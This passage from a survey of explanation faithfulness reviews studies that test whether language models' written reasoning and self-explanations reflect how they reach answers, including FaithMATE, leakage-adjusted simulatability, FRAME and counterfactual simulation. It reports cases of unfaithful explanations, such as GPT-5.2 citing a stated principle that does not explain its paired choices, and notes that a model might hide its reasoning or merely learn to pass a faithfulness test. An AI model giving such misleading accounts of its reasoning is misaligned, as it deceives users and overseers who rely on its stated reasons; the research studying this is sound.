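Unlike the 2021 test, CC-SHAP scores each example separately and does not require training a new model. But Parcalabescu and Frank count it as a measure of self-consistency. Two outputs can depend on the same words in different ways, as with "sleeping" and the guitar.

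*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) identifies internal features that a model uses both when it reasons in writing and when it answers directly. Removing these features had similar effects on both. This is stronger evidence that the reasoning and the answer are connected than finding that both depend on the same input words. However, the paper suggests that the model can use the features through either route, so an answer may draw on the same features as the reasoning without depending on the reasoning itself.

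### Training for one test and measuring the others

Pres and colleagues want to train models for consistency, and they include tests of written reasoning among the possible training objectives. But if a model learns to pass one of these tests, it may have become more faithful, or it may only have learned to pass that test.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, studied this with a method called FaithMATE. They had three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters write several chains of reasoning for each question in two multiple-choice sets, and scored the chains with one test. They then trained each model either to imitate the best-scoring chain or to prefer it to the worst-scoring one, and measured how the model did on the other tests. The study is also a chapter of Sun's doctoral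 thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

Four of the tests came from Lanham and colleagues: cutting the reasoning short, adding a mistake to it, paraphrasing it and replacing it with dots. Training on one of these tests improved the score on another in 96 of 144 comparisons. Unrelated tests would be expected to do so in about half, so these have something in common, but in a third of the comparisons the other score did not improve.

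The clearest conflict was between adding mistakes and paraphrasing. When Sun and colleagues trained models to change their answers after a mistake in the reasoning, the paraphrase score got worse in 8 of 12 cases. A model should change its answer after a mistake but not after a harmless rewording. Training that rewards only changing the answer can apparently make a model too sensitive to any change in the text.

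Another test measured whether the answer changes when the model unlearns the knowledge behind a step. Training on this test improved the scores for written reasoning in 47 of 55 comparisons (85%), and training on the written-reasoning tests improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 (83%). Sun and colleagues recommend the unlearning test as the more reliable training target, though these rates are nearly equal. The size of the gains varied more. On one dataset, training on the dots test produced about 79% of the improvement from training directly on unlearning, while training on shortened reasoning produced only 23%.

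Such gains are hard to interpret, as one example shows. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B correctly chose a spa trip as the strategy that would improve health, but wrote that the main benefits of a spa might not amount to better health. After training, it wrote that a spa trip implies rest and cited the given fact that rest is good for health. The new reasoning supports the answer much better, and a human rater would prefer it for that reason, but the improved text alone does not show that the model now chooses the answer because of the fact about rest. Sun and colleagues state that they measured how much the tests agree under training, not whether any of them is valid.

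The study left out the hint test because the test's results depend too much on how researchers decide whether a model has acknowledged the hint. It therefore does not show whether training a model on the other tests would make it more likely to mention a hint that changed its answer.

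## Predicting the model's output from its explanation

Someone who understands how a model reaches its answers should be able to predict some of them. Researchers can test explanations by asking an observer to predict the model's output with and without them, then comparing the observer's accuracy. They use "simulatability" for how well explanations help the observer predict the output. The test needs no reference explanation and no opinion about the explanation's text, and correctly predicting a model's mistake counts as much as predicting a correct answer.

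### People as observers

Park and colleagues ran an early version of this test with their system for explaining answers to questions about photographs. People saw an image, the question, the correct answer and an explanation, but not the model's answer. They then guessed whether the model had been right, which it had been in half of the cases.

| Explanation shown | VQA-X | ACT-X |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.5% |
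| Sentence only | 61.5% | 76.5% |
| Sentence and heat map, trained on ordinary descriptions | 66.5% | 72.5% |
| Sentence and heat map, trained on explanations | 70.0% | 80.5% |

The gains are large, but people may have achieved them by comparing the explanation with the correct answer. Suppose the correct answer to "Should we stop?" is "yes", and the explanation is that the light is green. An observer can infer that the model answered "no" without learning anything about why it did. If people had seen the model's answer instead of an explanation, they could have been right almost every time.

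Other results in the paper fit this reading. The version trained on ordinary descriptions, whose writers had not given reasons for anything, produced 72% of the full gain on both datasets. The gain was also larger on ACT-X, where the sentence depends heavily on the predicted activity. When the generator received the model's prediction instead of the correct activity, its CIDEr score on ACT-X fell from 58.7 to 22.0. The corresponding drop on VQA-X was only from 73.4 to 71.3. (These drops also depend on how often the model was wrong.)

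Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, asked people to predict how a model would answer questions about images, without showing them the correct answers beforehand. In one task, people guessed whether the model would be right. In another, they guessed its exact answer. Each of 280 crowd workers saw one question with 100 different images, 50 for practice and 50 for the test. Some workers received feedback after each practice image, and some saw an explanation, either a chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers (without the answers themselves) or one of two kinds of heat map.

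Feedback raised accuracy at predicting failures by 13 points, to about 76%, and accuracy at predicting the exact answer from 21% to 51%. Workers learned, for example, that the model usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture showed, and that it answered "What time is it?" with words like "daytime". The explanations made no statistically significant difference, with or without feedback. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that were not there.

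None of these explanations was a sentence, so the study does not contradict Park's results. But it shows that an observer can learn to predict a model's answers from its past answers alone, so feedback is a useful standard for judging any explanation.

Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020), in *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, obtained a more positive result without revealing the correct answer in advance. Their 90 participants completed more than 10,000 trials. Those who saw explanations predicted more accurately whether the system would be right, but the improvement was statistically significant only when the system was wrong. Some participants saw sentences, always together with other kinds of explanation. Rather than writing these sentences, the system selected them from human-written descriptions of regions of the photograph, choosing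 the regions by the answering model's attention. Participants could therefore learn from them what was in the picture as well as which regions the model had attended to.

### Adjusting for leaked answers

In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues applied the test to free-text rationales for written questions, and tried to correct for explanations that give away the answer. They compared four designs, all built from the language model T5-Base:

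- **Explain, then answer.** One model writes an explanation from the question, and another answers from both. This is the design of CAGE.
- **Explain every option, then answer.** A generator argues for each possible answer, and a second model chooses among the answers with their explanations. NILE works in a similar way.
- **Answer and explain separately.** One network performs both tasks, but it does not receive its answer when it writes the explanation.
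- **Answer, then explain.** One network answers and then explains the answer it gave, as in the joint e-SNLI model.

The observer was another T5-Base model. The researchers trained it to predict each system's outputs, hiding either the question or the explanation in some training examples so that it would learn to use both.

The observer's raw accuracy is a poor score for explanations. The observer may already be able to guess the output from the question, and an explanation such as "the answer is exhaustion" would let it succeed without conveying any reason. Hase and colleagues dealt with the first problem by subtracting the observer's accuracy without the explanation. For the second, they checked whether the observer could predict the output from the explanation alone. If it could, they counted the explanation as leaking. They then computed the average gain for each group:

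$$\text{LAS}_g=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\left(\mathbb 1[\hat y_i\mid x_i,\hat e_i]-\mathbb 1[\hat y_i\mid x_i]\right)$$

$$\text{LAS}=\tfrac12\left(\text{LAS}_0+\text{LAS}_1\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the input, $\hat y_i$ the model's output and $\hat e_i$ its explanation. Each indicator $\mathbb 1$ is 1 if the observer predicts the output correctly from the information after the bar, and 0 otherwise. Group 1 contains the $n_1$ leaking explanations, and group 0 contains the $n_0$ others.

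Suppose that eight of ten explanations leak, and that the observer gets one more of those eight cases right with the explanations than without them. On the other two cases, the observer gets one fewer right with the explanations. The plain average gain is $(1-1)/10=0$. But LAS gives the two groups equal weight, regardless of their size. Since $\text{LAS}_1=1/8=0.125$ and $\text{LAS}_0=-1/2$, the LAS is about $-0.19$, or $-19$ on the paper's percentage scale.

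Giving the groups equal weight matters because most explanations leak. The researchers estimate that about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E and about 97% of those in e-SNLI leak. They do not consider this a fault, since a good reason for an answer often reveals it. But with equal weighting, half of the e-SNLI score for human explanations comes from the 3% that do not leak.

Leakage can still raise an explanation's score after the adjustment. One system explained an answer about marathon runners with "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted", and "exhaustion" was one of the options. This leaking explanation earned a full point because the observer had failed to predict the answer from the question alone. Explanations that do not leak can also mislead the observer by pointing to a different answer. For a question about when people buy more products, the answer was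 "economic boom", but the human explanation was "being able to use", which is one of the wrong options. The observer predicted the answer correctly without this explanation but not with it.

### What the scores showed

The table gives LAS with 95% confidence intervals, and the observer's raw accuracy with the explanation. The CommonsenseQA explanations come from CoS-E version 1.0.

| Explanations | LAS, SNLI | Raw accuracy, SNLI | LAS, CommonsenseQA | Raw accuracy, CommonsenseQA |
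|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.31 ± 1.97 | 98.36% | 14.73 ± 3.84 | 90.11% |
| Explain, then answer | 0.55 ± 0.87 | 93.87% | 3.76 ± 1.83 | 82.21% |
| Explain every option, then answer | 6.74 ± 4.53 | 99.84% | 10.32 ± 3.39 | 88.53% |
| Answer and explain separately | −15.83 ± 1.81 | 93.72% | −7.07 ± 3.59 | 81.05% |
| Answer, then explain | 4.34 ± 4.12 | 99.97% | −1.31 ± 4.04 | 92.31% |

On CommonsenseQA, the model that answers first had the highest raw accuracy, but its LAS was slightly negative. About 86% of its explanations leaked, which accounts for much of that accuracy. The design that explains every option did best on both datasets and scored roughly as high as the human explanations.

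In both pairs of designs, the version that received a label before explaining did better than the version that did not. This is not what we would expect if explaining before answering made explanations more informative about the model. A generator that is given an answer can write an explanation that points to it. When the network explained without being given its answer, the explanations that did not leak the answer often misled the observer.

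The exact scores are unstable. With two other random seeds, the worst SNLI score was −5.55 and −4.66 instead of −15.83, although the ranking of the designs mostly stayed the same. When the researchers replaced T5 with the language model RoBERTa-Large on SNLI, the score for the same human explanations fell from 4.31 to −1.09, so how much the explanations help depends on the model that uses them.

Three of the researchers took the T5 observer's place for 600 examples to compare it with people. Their judgments of which explanations leaked had a rank correlation of 0.53 with T5's, but the correlation for the gain from each explanation was only 0.29. Of the 159 explanations that corrected a wrong prediction by T5, only 50 did the same for the human observer, and 104 made no difference, often because the person could already predict the answer from the question. The researchers could also guess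 the answer from 87 of the 214 explanations that T5 had classified as not leaking.

BLEU did not correlate with LAS, so generated explanations that resembled human ones were no more useful to the observer. The researchers also collected 902 usable ratings from crowd workers, who scored explanations from 1 to 5, and these did not correlate with LAS either. The best predictor of a rating was whether the explanation leaked its answer. Leaking explanations were rated about 0.2 points higher on CommonsenseQA and 0.3 points higher on SNLI, even though the instructions told workers to give low ratings to explanations that only repeat the answer. Raters may like explanations that clearly support an answer, but a developer who selects for high ratings will also select for leakage.

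Finally, Hase and colleagues tried to train for better explanations. They added an observer to the training of the two designs that use a single network, and rewarded explanations for

$$\alpha\log p(\hat y\mid x,\hat e)-(1-\alpha)\log p(\hat y\mid\hat e)$$

where $p$ is the observer's probability for the model's output. The reward increases if the observer can predict the output from the input and explanation together, and decreases if the explanation is enough by itself. With the more stable of two training methods, leakage in the model that answers first fell from 86% to 75% on CommonsenseQA. But only one of the four changes in LAS was statistically significant, an increase from −15.83 to −10.08 for the network that explains without its answer on SNLI. That score was still far below zero.

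### Predicting an output without knowing its cause

Even a perfect score would not show that the explanations are faithful, because an observer can predict the output for the input being explained just by knowing which answer the explanation supports. An observer who reads that a man cannot play a guitar and sleep at the same time will correctly predict "contradiction", even if the classifier relied only on the word "sleeping".

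Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, used this fact to test the scores themselves. They took the model's predicted label as the entire explanation. Nothing agrees better with a label than the label itself, so they reasoned that a good measure of agreement should satisfy three conditions:

- The bare label should score higher than any other explanation.
- Rewording the label should hardly affect the score, and changing its meaning should affect it a lot.
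- The score of the bare label should not depend on how accurate the model is.

No existing measure met all three on e-SNLI and the two versions of CoS-E. One of them closely resembled the method of Hase and colleagues, but without the adjustment for leakage. On e-SNLI, it gave the bare label a score of only 9.1 points, and the score differed by 33 points between the model's correct and incorrect predictions. This is probably because a pretrained observer can do the task itself. When the model is right, the observer can often guess the output from the input, so the explanation adds little. The model's mistakes are harder to guess, so the bare label adds much more.

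Chan and colleagues proposed an observer without pretraining, which starts from random weights and learns only from the model's outputs. With this observer, the bare label scored 54.8 points on e-SNLI, and the difference between correct and incorrect predictions shrank to 1.9. To create a similar condition for people, they encrypted 50 CoS-E examples by replacing each letter with the next one in the alphabet. Human observers also gained more from the bare label when the text was encrypted. But on CoS-E, the observer without pretraining was less sensitive to changes in meaning than one of the older measures. An observer that hardly knows English also seems poorly suited to evaluating explanations written for people.

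Hase and colleagues designed LAS to reduce the credit an explanation gets for restating the label, whereas Chan and colleagues, in FRAME, required such an explanation to score highest. Chan and colleagues sensibly conclude that agreement between explanation and label is not enough, because the text that maximizes it reveals very little about the model's reasoning. They add that using one model to observe another assumes that the two reason alike, and they recommend that researchers look beyond such measures.

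### Predicting answers to related questions

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) credits Hase and Bansal with distinguishing forward simulation, in which the observer predicts the output for the explained input, from counterfactual simulation, a harder test in which the observer predicts the output after the input changes. Counterfactual simulation would expose the "sleeping" classifier, which would still answer "contradiction" if a new premise made the explanation irrelevant. Restating the original label in the explanation also helps the observer less, since the new output may differ.

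*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied this test to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, explaining that the sandwich contains bacon and that people in Morocco, a mostly Muslim country, do not commonly eat pork. A reader of this explanation would expect GPT-4 to answer "yes" when asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, but it answered "no".

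Language models wrote the related questions. Human annotators on one dataset, and GPT-4 on the other, decided which answer the explanation implied, if any. Chen and colleagues defined precision as the share of these implied answers that the model actually gave. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. Explaining before answering gave no clear advantage over explaining afterwards. Precision barely correlated with people's ratings of how plausible the explanations were (0.01 to 0.02), although raters agreed with each other moderately well (0.38 to 0.39).

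These percentages are hard to interpret because the study did not measure how well people could predict the answers without the explanation. Blind guessing on yes-or-no questions is right half the time, and someone who knows the facts will often guess GPT-4's answer. Some failures may also occur because people and the model differ on a fact. If a model's explanation is that omnivores can use chopsticks, people will expect it to answer "yes" when asked whether pigs can. A model that wrongly classifies pigs as non-omnivores could answer "no" without contradicting its explanation.

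*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) added the missing comparison on StrategyQA. Explanations improved predictions by both people and language models. Of the two language models used as observers, the weaker gained an average of 30 points in accuracy from reasoning written before the answer and 32 points from explanations written after it. The stronger gained only 15 and 16 points, since it could predict more answers without explanations. The gains also depended on how the researchers had altered the questions. On one kind of altered question, the weaker observer was right only 40.5% of the time without an explanation, which is worse than guessing. It was probably allowed to decline to answer, so part of its gain may come from guessing when it would otherwise have declined.

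### A more favorable result from 2026

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) provide the most extensive positive evidence in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on seven datasets. A typical question lists the characteristics of a patient or an employee and asks whether the patient has heart disease or the employee is likely to leave. They paired each question with a related one, usually based on another record from the same dataset that differed in at most two characteristics, which avoided the unnatural inputs that random edits can create. This gave 7,000 pairs of questions.

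Five smaller or cheaper language models served as observers. Each saw the original question, the model's answer and the related question, and predicted the model's next answer with and without the explanation. Mayne and colleagues then calculated what share of the possible improvement the explanation had achieved:

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

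For Claude Opus 4.5, the explanations raised the observers' accuracy from 74.0% to 81.4%. This was 7.4 of a possible 26 points, a normalized simulatability gain (NSG) of 28%. All 18 models had a positive NSG, from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. Larger models had higher NSGs within the Qwen family, but there was no clear trend among the proprietary models.

To test whether the explanations reflect self-knowledge, the researchers replaced each one with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. Nisbett and Wilson had applied the same test to people.

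| Model family | NSG, own explanation | NSG, another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, observers predicted a model's answers significantly better from its own explanation than from another model's. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 emphasized the employee's short time at the company, while Claude cited low pay, a junior position, age and education. When the researchers changed the record to show more education and a longer time at the company, the two models gave different answers. All five observers predicted each model's answer correctly from its own explanation and incorrectly from the other model's.

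But another model's explanation provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit. Most of what helped the observers was therefore available to an outsider who knew only the question and the answer. Without an explanation, observers often expected a changed record to change the answer when it did not, and explanations may have helped partly by correcting this general habit. When the answer did not change, the observer Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change in 39% of cases without explanations and in 20% with them. An explanation that mentions the main reasons for an answer could reduce this error even if the model had weighed those reasons differently.

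NSG also varied widely between tasks. It was 42.8% on a diabetes dataset but only 6.0% on Moral Machines, a set of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. All the Gemma models had a negative score on Moral Machines, meaning their explanations made the observers' predictions worse. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle against taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve. A preference for saving women would explain both choices, but the stated principle explains only the first.

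For about 6% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model, all five observers were wrong after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations "highly misleading", even if the observers would also have been wrong without them.

Some prediction errors are unavoidable because a model may answer the same question differently when asked again. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of faithfulness should allow for this randomness instead of relying on a single run. Mayne and colleagues estimated its effect for two models by collecting repeated answers. An observer who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would reach an NSG of 77.8%, compared with the 35.6% they measured, so randomness explains only some of the prediction errors.

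The result also depends on the observers. Explanations raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 11.9 points, but raised that of Gemini 3 Flash, the best observer, by only 4.8 points from a baseline of 79%. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that language models acting as observers can bypass the explanation, which would make their accuracy a poor measure of the explanation's quality. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that they did not use the most capable observers. They also note that a good average does not guarantee good results in safety-critical cases, and that a model with a motive to hide its reasoning might behave differently.

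The finding did not extend to the odd behaviors that Karvonen and colleagues collected later in 2026. Before special training, the explanations of Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B did not help any of five observers, which ranged from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference in tasks may explain this. A model that explains a medical prediction can choose from a short list of characteristics that obviously matter, and another model can often guess which ones it used. It is much harder to guess that a model misstates a function's range because of the names of its parameters.
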